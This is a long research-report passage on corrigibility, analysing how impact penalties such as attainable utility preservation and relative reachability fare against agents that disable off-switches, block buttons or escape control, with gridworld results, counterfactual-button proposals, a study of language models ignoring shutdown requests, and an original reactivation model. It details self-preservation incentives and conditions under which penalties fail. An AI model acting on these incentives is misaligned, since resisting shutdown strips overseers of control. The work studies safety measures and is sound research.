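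A simpler penalty, which measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, caused no interference even when the baseline was the starting state. The agent could never return to the starting state, so every action incurred the maximum penalty and the penalty didn't affect its choices.

Like the customer, a technician on her way to the switch is about to make a change that the agent cannot reverse. The agent might interfere in milder ways than disabling the switch, such as keeping her busy elsewhere or making sure she never hears about the parcels.

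Offsetting is the corresponding problem with the inaction baseline. In another of the simulations, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end unless the agent takes it off, which earns a reward of 50. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Only versions limited to penalising irreversible losses reliably prevented this. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so there was no penalty to offset.

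The stepwise baseline removed the incentive in every version. It penalises each change once, when the agent makes it, and the next baseline includes that change.

Under the inaction baseline, the robot that crushes parcels and then resists the technician is also offsetting. It would still have been on at five if it had stayed idle, and resisting restores that outcome. Offsetting can also lead a robot to switch itself off. Suppose the warehouse would have scrapped the robot at noon if it had been idle, but kept it because it worked well. In the baseline the robot has been off since noon, so it incurs a penalty of 1 at every step it stays on. It then has a reason to switch itself off as soon as its remaining work is worth less than the remaining penalties.

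Some offsetting is desirable. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and ought to close it again. Naiff and Goel consider it more dangerous to reverse changes made long ago, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. As a compromise, an agent could choose a plan for a fixed number of steps and compare the result with doing nothing over the same steps. It would then have a reason to offset recent changes but not old ones, although effects that appeared after the fixed period would not be penalised.

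This compromise has a mixed effect on the off-switch. Suppose the robot cuts the wire to its switch at three o'clock to get past a shelf, and can reconnect it before the technician arrives at five. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts that run past five, the robot receives a penalty of 1 for cutting the wire and another 1 for reconnecting it, so it has no reason to make the repair. If a single comparison covers the whole afternoon, the robot receives a penalty of 1 if it leaves the wire cut and no penalty if it reconnects it. The robot therefore repairs the switch, but it receives no penalty for the time when nobody could have switched it off.

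### What doing nothing means

Both inaction baselines depend on what the no-op does. For Krakovna and colleagues it amounts to being off for one step, while Turner treats it as standby. He argues that an agent on standby influences the outside world in much the same way as one that is shut down, so he thinks a penalty calculated by imagining that the agent stops midway through its plan should also guard against the effects of switching it off midway.

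Shutdown and standby plausibly have the same effect on the outside world for a short time. But they affect the agent's attainable utility differently, since it drops to zero in a shutdown and hardly changes on standby.

Standby also leads to a different future, because people react to idle machines. A robot that stands still for a week looks broken, and Turner thought people would be more likely to shut down an agent that had done nothing for a while. This affects the inaction rollouts of 2018, which run to the end of an epoch that might last 100 years, because few owners would keep a motionless robot running that long.

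Suppose the agent is certain that someone would eventually switch it off if it stood idle. The rollout after any ordinary action then ends with the agent off, as does the rollout after a no-op, so the zero-unit rule freezes the agent. This happens even if the agent, unlike the one in Lemma 3, is confident that nobody would switch it off while it was working, because it is idle in both rollouts. To prevent this, people would have to promise to leave the agent on even if it stood idle for the whole epoch.

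The two definitions also give different penalties to an agent that has to maintain itself. Suppose a robot's battery lasts eight hours on standby. If doing nothing means standby, the battery will be flat by evening, so plugging in the charger means the robot will be on instead of off. The penalty is as large as the one for disabling an off-switch that someone is certain to use. If doing nothing means being off for each step, the battery hardly drains, so plugging in the charger makes a much smaller difference.

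Krakovna and colleagues' definition implicitly assumes that an agent that is off for one step is on again for the next, although nobody in the model has switched it on. This is because the agent's attainable utility after a no-op is defined as what it could achieve by acting from the next step onwards. A rollout of a hundred no-ops therefore amounts to a hundred consecutive one-step shutdowns, and the agent could resume its work after any of them.

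Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that is harmful to interrupt suddenly. If the warehouse robot is holding a crate above its head when the technician reaches the switch, and cutting the power will make it drop the crate, the default already includes a broken crate. The robot therefore incurs no penalty for throwing the crate down first.

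Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a better default for the car would be to follow the road, but they add that such defaults are hard to define without referring to the task. The equivalent default for the robot would be to put down whatever it is holding and then stop.

### When the agent's forecast turns out wrong

Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty depends on what the agent predicts will happen if it does nothing, and that prediction can be badly wrong. Turner examines this in a version of his three-square world that he calls "Bad priors". Switching the agent off now takes two turns, one for the human to bring out the switch and another to press it. The agent already stands in its goal square and puts the chance of shutdown at only 0.1 per cent. Disabling the switch would raise the agent's expected score by 0.001 but incur a scaled penalty of 0.002, so the agent does nothing.

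Then the human brings out the switch. The agent now expects to be off very soon if it does nothing, so disabling the switch would be a large departure from that outcome. Turner reuses the scaled penalty of 1.9 from his example with a 95 per cent chance of shutdown, and the agent again does nothing.

He includes the case because an agent might try to make its mistaken expectations come true. It would have a reason to if its first forecast remained the baseline, since that forecast gave it a 99.9 per cent chance of staying on. The stepwise baseline is updated with the latest observation, so the original mistake stops mattering once the agent sees the human take out the switch.

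Before that observation, the penalty offers much less protection against actions that disable the switch and also help with the task. The agent still has no reason to disable the switch just to survive, because the penalty is twice the benefit both before and after the observation. But suppose the agent would score 0.9 if it stayed on and 0 if someone switched it off, and that pushing a cabinet in front of the switch would keep it on and raise its score to 0.95. If the agent thinks the chance of shutdown is 0.1 per cent, moving the cabinet raises its expected score by about 0.051 and incurs a penalty of 0.002, so it moves the cabinet. If it thinks the chance is 95 per cent, the gain is 0.905 and the penalty is 1.9, so it leaves the cabinet where it is.

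The early action also changes the later baseline. Once the cabinet is in place, the agent will stay on if it does nothing, so moving the cabinet away would incur a penalty, just as repairing a disabled switch would.

A smaller impact unit raises the penalty for blocking the switch. If the budget times the unit were 0.001 instead of 0.5, the penalty would be 1 even when the agent forecast only a 0.1 per cent chance of shutdown, and the agent would leave the cabinet alone. But however small the unit, the penalty still shrinks as the agent's estimate of the chance of shutdown falls, so operators who keep their plans secret weaken the protection.

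### Fixing the button's state by assumption

Some proposals avoid relying on the agent's forecast. They have the agent plan for the case in which people press the button and the case in which they don't, ignoring what would actually cause either. The usual notation is do(button = pressed), which means setting the button to "pressed" by assumption, cutting its links to anything that could cause a press, and working out the consequences.

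In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell apply this to the two-step button case that Soares and colleagues studied. Their agent contains two planners, which they call subagents. One pursues the normal goal and plans as though the button will stay unpressed. The other pursues a shutdown goal and plans as though the button will be pressed. If either vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action instead.

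Each planner is certain of the button's state, so each will agree to hand over control if it is wrong. Once the agent sees the button's state, the planner that was right takes over. Until then, neither will accept an action that serves its goal less well than the default. The shutdown planner would therefore presumably veto building a machine that pursued the normal goal and ignored the button. Since both planners assume that nothing can influence the button, neither has a reason to tamper with it. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of this claim, because bets with outsiders who hold ordinary beliefs might create such a reason.

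An example from the discussion under the post shows why the planners have to assume the button's state instead of using ordinary conditional probabilities. There are three equally likely cases. In the first, people press the button, and in the second, nobody does. Both planners score 0 in each of these cases. In the third, the agent gains control of the button, which gives the normal planner 6 and the shutdown planner −6. The agent must decide in advance whether it would press the button in the third case.

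With conditional probabilities, the normal planner averages over the cases where the button stays unpressed, and the shutdown planner averages over the cases where it is pressed. If the agent would press the button in the third case, the normal planner's average is 0 and the shutdown planner's is −3. If it would not, the averages are 3 and 0 respectively. Both planners therefore prefer to leave the button unpressed, so they agree to manipulate it. When each planner assumes its own button state in every case, they lose this reason to manipulate the button because controlling it no longer affects either score. The commenter who raised the example accepted this answer. Armstrong and Levinstein also use ordinary conditional probabilities, but their agent can't exploit them this way because the start signal has passed through the wire before the agent acts.

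Commenters also pointed out that neither planner has a reason to let people reach the button, since each assumes that the button will end up in the right state by itself. One commenter imagined the agent putting the button in a high-security vault full of sensors, with no people inside. Wentworth and Lorell concede that they did not design the agent to keep the button working or the operators alive.

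Anyone who knows that buttons get pressed when people press them could also win bets against an agent with this false certainty. Another commenter described an investment that costs 1 now and pays 10 at every later step. The shutdown planner is certain that there will be no later steps, so it would veto the investment. Wentworth and Lorell answered that the veto depends on how the shutdown goal scores the investment, which may differ from how the normal goal scores it.

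Choosing a default action again raises the problem of defining "doing nothing". A planner that aims for shutdown may accept the obvious default, doing nothing, and veto everything else. Wentworth and Lorell say that it must therefore be possible to satisfy the shutdown goal better than the default does. One way is for the goal to rank being off above being idle, which requires a model that distinguishes the two.

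*Stop button*, an earlier proposal, makes an assumption about the people instead of the button. One part of the agent's score assumes that someone tries to press the button, and rewards the agent if the press succeeds and the agent shuts down. The other part assumes that nobody tries, and rewards the agent for its normal task. The agent would lose the first reward if it cut the wires, so it has a reason to keep the button working. It gains nothing by manipulating people into pressing the button or leaving it alone, because each part of the score already assumes whether someone tries to press it.

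*Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a related design in which the agent ignores a hand moving towards the button and responds only to the press. In "Bad priors", the penalty for disabling the switch rises sharply when the human begins to reach for it. An agent that ignores the hand doesn't depend on forecasts, but it also can't use the warning to put down a crate before the press.

The main objection to *Stop button* came from a critic who asked what the agent would do in the real world, where people's wishes depend on how it behaves, since by design they never do in training. The agent might notice the difference and conclude that its training no longer applied. It would also have a reason to find out whether it was in training or the real world, for instance by alarming people to see whether they reached for the button, and to protect itself until it knew. The proposal's author replied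 that training could vary when people try to press the button, but later accepted that relying on counterfactuals alone takes the agent too far from real situations.

The critic also pointed out that the agent could build a second machine with no button. The author agreed, and thought an impact measure should prevent this.

An impact penalty could use the same assumption. Suppose the agent in the three-square world calculated its penalties as though someone were certain to try to switch it off. Doing nothing would then lead to shutdown and blocking the switch would prevent it, so blocking the switch would have a scaled penalty of 2 whatever the agent's real forecast, and the agent would leave the cabinet alone from the start. The disadvantage is that this calculation would remove the approval incentive, because an agent that treats people's attempts to switch it off as fixed incurs no penalty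 for making them want to.

### Whether anyone switches the agent back on

Each of these comparisons includes a branch in which the agent is off, and the result depends on whether it stays off. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this in a footnote. If the gas blocked the start signal, the people who built the agent would probably question their estimate of the odds and try again. The agent would then come on a few minutes late in the world where it was supposed never to come on. If it behaved the same way there, even taking over the world would barely count as impact, because the baseline would include the same takeover a few minutes later.

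They leave a full discussion for elsewhere, but suggest that a method could be adapted to make the agent ignore later attempts. The baseline would then be a world in which people built an agent, failed to start it and gave up. That may be the most useful comparison, although it is a stipulation rather than a forecast of what people would do.

Reactivation would also complicate the proposals that fix the button's state. For a button that people might press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell suggest adding one planner for each possible time of the first press and one for the case in which nobody presses it. Ten steps would therefore require eleven planners. If people can also switch the agent back on, the first press no longer determines what follows. Ten steps then allow 1,024 patterns of on and off, each of which would need its own planner, and every planner has a veto. *Information bottleneck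 for counterfactual corrigibility* proposes a more general objective, which rewards the agent for a causal connection between what people want and what happens. What people want could in principle include restarting the agent, but the designers would still have to specify how the agent should treat the time between shutdown and restart.

Turner's formalism has no reactivation after shutdown, while Krakovna and colleagues' no-op has the agent back on at the next step. Neither covers the case where a technician switches the robot off at five, inspects it overnight and decides in the morning whether to switch it on again. Her decision may depend on what the robot did during the day. If it crushed parcels, for example, she might leave it off for another week. What the robot does at noon can therefore affect when or whether she switches it back on, even if she would have switched it off at five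 anyway. To measure that effect, the inaction branch must include a forecast of her decision in the morning as well as her action at five.

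## Gridworld tests of the off-switch

A gridworld is a small simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Researchers have built gridworlds with an off-switch to see which versions of the impact penalty stop an agent from disabling the switch. The results depend on the baseline, on whether the penalty counts every change in the agent's abilities or only losses, and on whether it counts effects that take several steps to appear.

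### The 2019–2020 penalty

The version of AUP in these tests is simpler than the 2018 one. Turner and colleagues give the agent a finite set of auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, judged by the i-th of them. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Doubling every auxiliary reward would double this figure without changing anything of substance, so the penalty needs a scale. Designers can divide by the penalty of some mild action, as with the 2018 impact unit. In the experiments, Turner and colleagues instead divided by the total the agent could attain after a no-op:

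Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and the weight λ takes over the role of the 2018 budget. Loosely speaking, λ expresses how wrong the designers think the task reward might be.

An action that reduces every attainable utility from its normal level to zero has a penalty equal to the scale, so it lowers the agent's reward by λ. In most of these gridworlds, finishing the task has this effect, because the episode ends at the goal and the agent can attain nothing afterwards. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the net reward is 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never goes there.

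### Losses only, or any change

Relative reachability, in its standard form, penalises the agent only for losing access to states. AUP also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues argue that this is needed to keep the agent correctable by its designers, even though getting better at pursuing the right objective seems harmless. Suppose the agent predicts that doing nothing will lead to shutdown, and it hides in the factory. It can now achieve more than it could have achieved when off, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero.

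If the attainable utility of a goal is 1 while the agent is on and 0 once it is off, a loss-only penalty for escaping an expected shutdown is max(0 − 1, 0) = 0, while an absolute-difference penalty is |0 − 1| = 1. If the agent shuts itself down when it would otherwise have stayed on, both penalties are 1. The loss-only penalty therefore discourages the agent from shutting itself down unexpectedly but not from escaping an expected shutdown.

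Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can hinder the agent from making desirable changes. For example, a robot that repairs a jammed conveyor belt incurs a penalty because the repair makes many goals easier to achieve.

### Delayed effects

Turner and colleagues illustrate the second design choice with an agent that will go off unless it disables its switch at step 1 or step 2. Its only auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step it is on. If it disables the switch at step 1, it can collect 1/(1 − γ). If it does nothing at step 1, it can still disable the switch at step 2, and the best policy for the auxiliary goal does exactly that. The paper values the no-op at γ/(1 − γ), which makes the penalty for disabling the switch at step 1

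1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1

A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ) − 0, which is 250 when γ is 0.996. The one-step penalty is so small because it compares disabling the switch now with disabling it a moment later. (Under the paper's own definition of the goal, the agent is on during step 1 in both cases, so the two values should be equal and the penalty should be 0. That only strengthens the point.)

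At step 2, the no-op leads straight to shutdown and is worth 1, while disabling the switch is worth 250. The penalty is 249 and the scale is 1, so with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 167 by disabling the switch, compared with at most 0.003 at step 1. A one-step penalty therefore deters the agent only just before shutdown, and an agent that plans ahead will disable the switch earlier.

Inaction rollouts fix this. After the rollout that begins with disabling the switch, the agent is still on and can collect 1/(1 − γ), whereas after the rollout that contains only no-ops, it is off and can collect nothing. The penalty is now the full 250, even at step 1.

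The rollout has this effect only if it runs past the shutdown. A nine-step rollout would miss a shutdown due at step twelve, because the agent would still be on at the end of both rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues avoid a cut-off by averaging attainable utility over the whole rollout, giving the k-th step a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. If being on is worth 1, being off is worth 0 and an idle agent would be shut down after n steps, the penalty for disabling the switch is γⁿ. This penalty is still small when the shutdown is distant. With γ at 0.99, it is 0.98 for a shutdown two steps away but only 0.37 for one a hundred steps away.

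### The Correction environment

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in a gridworld called Correction. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it disables the off-switch by touching it. The episode ends after two steps unless the agent has disabled the switch. A yellow indicator appears one step before shutdown and turns red at shutdown. The agent cannot reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to fail at its task. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If it disables the switch, the experimenters subtract 2 from its performance score, a penalty the agent does not observe.

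Each trial used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions, which assigned every state a number between 0 and 1. γ was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. The "model-free" agent had no model of its environment and learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. It acted at random for the first 4,000 and mostly followed its best policy so far for the rest. Its reported performance is an average over 50 trials. The other penalised agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The AUP planners used the auxiliary values that the model-free agent had learned.

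| Agent | Baseline | What it counts | Inaction rollouts | Result in Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Any change | Yes | Left the switch alone |
| Inaction AUP | Inaction since the start | Any change | Yes | Left the switch alone |
| Starting-state AUP | Starting state | Any change | Yes | Disabled it |
| Decrease AUP | Stepwise inaction | Losses only | Yes | Disabled it |
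| Relative reachability | Inaction since the start | Losses only | Yes | Disabled it |
| Model-free AUP | Stepwise inaction | Any change | No | Disabled it |
| Standard | None | Nothing | No | Disabled it |

Both agents that were penalised only for decreases in the values they tracked disabled the off-switch, because avoiding shutdown decreased none of those values. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass the test if it used a stepwise baseline and absolute differences.

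The model-free agent failed because of delayed effects. It learned the value of a no-op followed by the best possible actions, and it had no model to simulate a longer wait. It was penalised very little for disabling the switch early, and reaching the goal was still worth 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and then it had no reason to reach the goal.

Turner and colleagues give the same explanation for the starting-state agent, but that agent did use rollouts. A simpler explanation is that the agent was switched on in its starting state, so staying on kept it close to its baseline.

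For the planner that passed, disabling the switch at step 1 would have incurred a penalty of about 0.67, more than the 0.33 it could gain at the goal. The margin depends on λ. If the agent could touch the switch on its first step, the whole plan would be worth roughly 1 − 2λ, which is positive for any λ below 0.5. Turner and colleagues varied λ only for the model-free agent, so their results don't show whether the planner would still have passed with a smaller λ. They found that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollouts covered the relevant events.

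### The Survival Incentive environment

Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test in an environment from Turner's work called Survival Incentive, where, as before, the agent can disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached the goal. They compared three measures of deviation: attainable utility, relative reachability and unreachability, which measures only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

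| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Left the switch alone | Disabled it |
| Relative reachability, any change | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Left the switch alone | Disabled it |
| Attainable utility, any change | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |

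Discounting made no difference to the reachability measures. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, and this one is stochastic.

With the inaction baseline, the results confirm the pattern in Correction and extend it to relative reachability, which passed once it counted gains in ability. Unreachability passed without counting them, presumably because an agent that has disabled the switch can no longer reach its baseline state, in which it is off.

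The starting-state results contradict those of Turner and colleagues, whose starting-state agent disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents avoided disabling the switch because doing so was irreversible. On this reading, the agents treated the switch like a vase or any other breakable object, regardless of its function. Different penalty weights may also have contributed to the disagreement. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 in their comparison and found that a weight above 1 changed the result.

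The same search strengthens the evidence that the loss-only penalties fail. If any of the eight weights had reliably protected the switch, the search should have selected it, but a larger weight has no effect when the penalty is zero.

### An agent that gets stuck

Krakovna and colleagues add that their result does not hold in Safe Interruptibility, an older environment in which interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a grid that the agent crosses to reach a goal, with one square on the direct route that has a 50 per cent chance of freezing it. A button off the route disables the interruption. The direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if nothing stops the agent, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. If a frozen agent scores nothing, the direct route averages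 21, so an agent without a penalty presses the button.

Krakovna and colleagues do not explain why the penalty fails here, but the layout suggests a reason. An idle agent is switched off in Survival Incentive, but in Safe Interruptibility it never reaches the dangerous square, so the agent in the inaction baseline is free to move. Getting stuck is then a large deviation from the baseline, which gives the agent an incentive to press the button to help avoid it. The warehouse robot that crushed parcels had the same incentive.

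The stepwise baseline would probably not help much, even with rollouts. The agent stands still in both rollouts, so it isn't interrupted in either. Pressing the button makes it safer to reach the squares beyond the dangerous one, but an agent that hasn't pressed it could still do so after the rollout. The two attainable utilities therefore differ by little more than the loss from a short delay.

The agent also loses less by being stuck than by having the episode end. An auxiliary goal that rewards the square where the agent is stuck keeps its full value, whereas the end of the episode reduces the value of every goal to zero. The penalty's success in Correction therefore depends partly on modelling shutdown as a terminal state.

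### What the gridworlds leave out

None of these environments tests reactivation, because Correction and Survival Incentive end at shutdown and an agent that gets stuck in Safe Interruptibility stays stuck.

Correction also leaves out much of what makes it difficult to correct an agent. The shutdown follows a timer and would happen however well the agent behaved. The inaction baseline passes because an idle agent would have been shut down at the same moment. The test doesn't cover shutdowns that the agent provokes. The planners have a perfect model, so they never underestimate the chance of shutdown. There is no separate action for self-shutdown, so the test doesn't show whether the penalty would deter an agent from switching itself off when it had something to gain by doing so.

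### Work since 2025

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have put an agent with an impact penalty in an environment with an off-switch. The closest work is theoretical: *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a penalty based on AUP in a version of the off-switch game. The assistant can act at once and bypass the switch; wait for a human to approve the action or turn the assistant off; or turn itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five terms that reward, in descending order of weight, deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task.

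Nayebi proves that the best policy in the one-round game is always to wait. The weight on deference is so large that waiting beats anything the assistant could gain on truthfulness, impact and the task combined, and the proof would work without the impact penalty. The penalty also differs from AUP in two ways. It compares the auxiliary scores of states themselves, whereas AUP compares what the agent could attain from them. Its no-op leaves the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is the present state rather than a forecast of what would follow from inaction. Nayebi extends the guarantee to several rounds with some probability of error, but shutdown is still a state the assistant never leaves.

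*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a penalty modelled on AUP to language-model agents, but tests it on coding problems and text-based games without an off-switch.

Other recent gridworlds have an off-switch but no impact penalty. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter episodes. The agents can press buttons that postpone shutdown, and the aim is for them to choose at random among the available lengths. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an agent crosses a gridworld with shutdown squares that it can disable. When the reward for accepting shutdown is large and no shutdown signal arrives, the best policy is to keep stepping back onto the square until a signal arrives. Soares and colleagues predicted this problem for agents with too large a reward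 for shutting down. A penalty on any change in ability should discourage this behaviour, because returning to the square makes shutdown more likely than doing nothing would. However, nobody seems to have tested the combination.

Recent shutdown tests on language models address a different question if the models have no explicit impact penalty, and *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes none in the seven models it tested. The study inserted shutdown requests into records of software work, and the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent, which rose to 47.5 per cent when the model had no way to verify the request. The test measures whether a model stops when told to, not whether it would try to prevent the request, which is the behaviour an impact penalty is meant to discourage.

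## What changes when the agent can be switched on again

Most formal models still treat shutdown as permanent. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), people switch the agent off with some probability at each step, after which it receives no reward. The agent can also accept a penalty to escape human control for good. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) is closer to ordinary practice. Shutdown ends a run, and people can then choose the next action and start a new run. But if rewards in the new run don't count towards the old one, the agent loses as much reward as it would in a permanent shutdown.

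To show what a restart changes, a model has to include the agent's prospects after the restart. The model below does this as simply as possible. Its calculation and figures are original to this report.

### A small model of reactivation

Suppose the warehouse robot will shut down at the end of the current step unless it disables its switch, in which case it stays on permanently. If it shuts down, it comes back on with probability ρ at each step and then stays on. Its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step it is on.

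Being on for good is worth V(on) = 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996. Being off pays nothing now but may lead back to being on:

V(off) = γ · [ρ · V(on) + (1 − ρ) · V(off)]

Since V(on) also equals 1 + γ · V(on), subtracting one equation from the other gives

V(on) − V(off) = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ρ))

The robot is on during the current step whether or not it disables the switch, so the two actions differ only from the next step onwards. Disabling the switch therefore changes attainable utility by

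g = γ / (1 − γ(1 − ρ))

This is the number of steps the robot expects to miss, with later steps discounted. The scaled penalty is g divided by the value of doing nothing, Q(∅) = 250 − g.

| Chance of restart per step (ρ) | Average off spell | g | Q(∅) | Scaled penalty for disabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent | 249 | 1 | 249 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 199 | 51 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 71 | 179 | 0.40 |
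| 0.1 | 10 steps | 9.6 | 240 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 step | 1.0 | 249 | 0.004 |

The first row matches the example from Turner and colleagues in which the agent has one last chance to disable its switch. From the first row to the last, g falls by a factor of 250, but the scaled penalty falls by a factor of about 62,000. The prospect of a restart reduces the change and also increases the scale, because an agent that expects to return can attain a lot by doing nothing.

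The model simplifies by assuming that the shutdown is certain and immediate, that disabling the switch always works and carries no penalty, and that the chance of a restart never varies. It also assumes that the robot returns with the same memory and objective, in a world that offers it the same opportunities as before. The assumption about opportunities can fail even in a video game. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites a study of curiosity-driven agents that avoided dying, even though death only sent them back to the start, because they had become too familiar with the start to find anything new there.

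The assumption that the robot stays on after its return needs no promise from the operators. It nearly follows from the definition of attainable utility, which is calculated using the best possible plan for each goal. For the goal of being on, the best plan after a restart is to disable the switch straight away. A robot that people switch off every night is therefore penalised as though disabling the switch would spare it only one night. For off spells averaging ten steps, g would be about 31 instead of 9.6 if the robot could no longer reach the switch after its return and faced a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step.

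### When the smaller penalty matters

A smaller penalty does no harm if the agent's incentive to resist shutdown shrinks in proportion. Suppose the robot receives reward c for every step it is on, and would otherwise be off for g steps. Disabling the switch then gains it c · g in reward and, without scaling, adds a penalty of λ · g. So the robot disables the switch if c is greater than λ and leaves it alone if c is smaller, however long it would be off.

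The prospect of a restart can also greatly reduce how much reward an agent would give up to escape human control. In the choice described in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step and, while under human control, faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step. If shutdown is permanent, remaining under control is worth about 72 and escaping is worth 250 minus the reward lost in the escape, so the agent would give up to 178 to escape. If people restart the agent after ten steps on average, remaining under control is worth 228, and the agent would give up no more than 22.

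Scaling the penalty spoils this balance. The robot now gains c · g and loses λ · g/Q(∅), so disabling the switch pays whenever

c · Q(∅) > λ

The left side is what the robot would earn from its task if it let the technician switch it off. The better its prospects after a restart, the less the penalty protects the switch. With λ at 0.67 and a task that pays 0.01 per step, the robot disables the switch if it expects to be off for less than about 690 steps, and accepts a longer off spell. (A task that pays 1 per step defeats the penalty even when shutdown is permanent, since the gain is 249 and the cost is 0.67 × 249, or 167.)

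A task with a deadline is worse. Suppose the robot has one parcel to load before the evening truck leaves, the job is worth 1, and any off spell would make it miss the truck. Its reason to stay on is worth 1 however short the off spell is. With the scaled penalty, disabling the switch pays when

1 > 0.67 · g / (250 − g)

which means when g is below about 150. That corresponds to an average off spell of about 375 steps. The calculation assumes that the robot can load the parcel almost immediately. If the reward came later, discounting would reduce it and the limit would be lower.

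A larger weight on the penalty would help only up to a point. λ would have to exceed 2.5 to stop the robot with the parcel from disabling its switch if the off spell averaged 100 steps, 25 if it averaged ten, and 250 if it lasted one. But in the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode. Even at λ = 1, the robot would disable its switch to avoid any off spell averaging less than about 250 steps.

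Dodging even a ten-step pause may do serious harm. The penalty depends on how much the robot would lose by being off, and people may need the pause for something worth far more than that loss. The technician, for example, might need ten steps to free a colleague's sleeve from the conveyor belt. A robot that disables its switch to avoid a short pause also removes people's means of shutting it down permanently later.

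### World time and experienced time

The model so far counts every time step in the world, including those when the agent is switched off. A designer could instead count only the steps the agent experiences, so that the last step before a shutdown and the first step after the restart are consecutive.

Take an off spell of exactly k steps. In world time, the robot misses the next k payments, so

g = γ + γ² + … + γᵏ = γ(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

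If the agent counts only the time steps it experiences, it receives a reward of 1 now and 1 at the next step, even if it is shut down in between. Disabling the switch therefore doesn't change its reward unless the shutdown is permanent.

| Length of off spell | g in world time | Scaled penalty in world time | g in experienced time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 10 steps | 9.8 | 0.04 | 0 |
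| 100 steps | 82 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1,000 steps | 244 | 44 | 0 |
| Permanent | 249 | 249 | 249 |

In world time, the robot with the parcel disables its switch to avoid any off spell with a fixed length of up to 229 steps. When the length was random, the limit was an average of 375 steps. The robot loses less from a random off spell than from a fixed one of the same average length, because many random spells are short and discounting limits how much the long ones add to the loss.

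In experienced time, only the chance that the agent never returns matters. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the technician will scrap the robot instead of restarting it, g is 24.9 whether she would otherwise restart it the next morning or ten years later. The length of a maintenance shutdown therefore gives the robot no reason to resist it, since a task that rewards each experienced step loses nothing while the robot is off. Using experienced time does not deter the robot with the parcel from disabling its switch. The truck leaves in world time, so a shutdown would still lose the robot its reward of 1, and the penalty for disabling the switch would be zero. Auxiliary goals with deadlines would restore part of the penalty, because some of them would become unreachable while the robot was off.

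The task and the auxiliary goals could use different measures of time. If the task uses world time and the auxiliary goals use experienced time, the robot can gain by avoiding a temporary shutdown and incurs no penalty for doing so. If the task uses experienced time and the auxiliary goals use world time, a steady task gives the robot no reason to avoid the shutdown, and disabling the switch still incurs a penalty.

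The 2018 version of AUP does not specify whether time spent switched off counts as steps for the agent. If people restart the agent, the record it scores might contain a blank entry for each missed step, or it might resume directly after the last entry. With blank entries, an off period longer than the agent's horizon leaves its attainable utility at zero, just as a permanent shutdown does. Without them, the record has no gap, however long the agent was off. Turner's list of flaws also includes the related problem of what happens if time doesn't come in discrete steps.

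### What becomes of the 2018 results

The 2018 version gives every goal an attainable utility of zero after shutdown because it assumes that a blank tape scores zero and that the tape stays blank. Reactivation removes the second assumption. A goal can then score above zero after a shutdown if the agent is switched back on early enough in the horizon to achieve something.

In Turner's three-square world, let r be the chance that the agent, once switched off, is switched on again in time to reach any square. If there is a 95 per cent chance that the human presses the switch, the scaled penalty for disabling it falls from 1.9 to 1.9 · (1 − r). When r exceeds about 0.47, the penalty is less than 1, and Turner's general guarantee that the agent won't disable the switch no longer applies.

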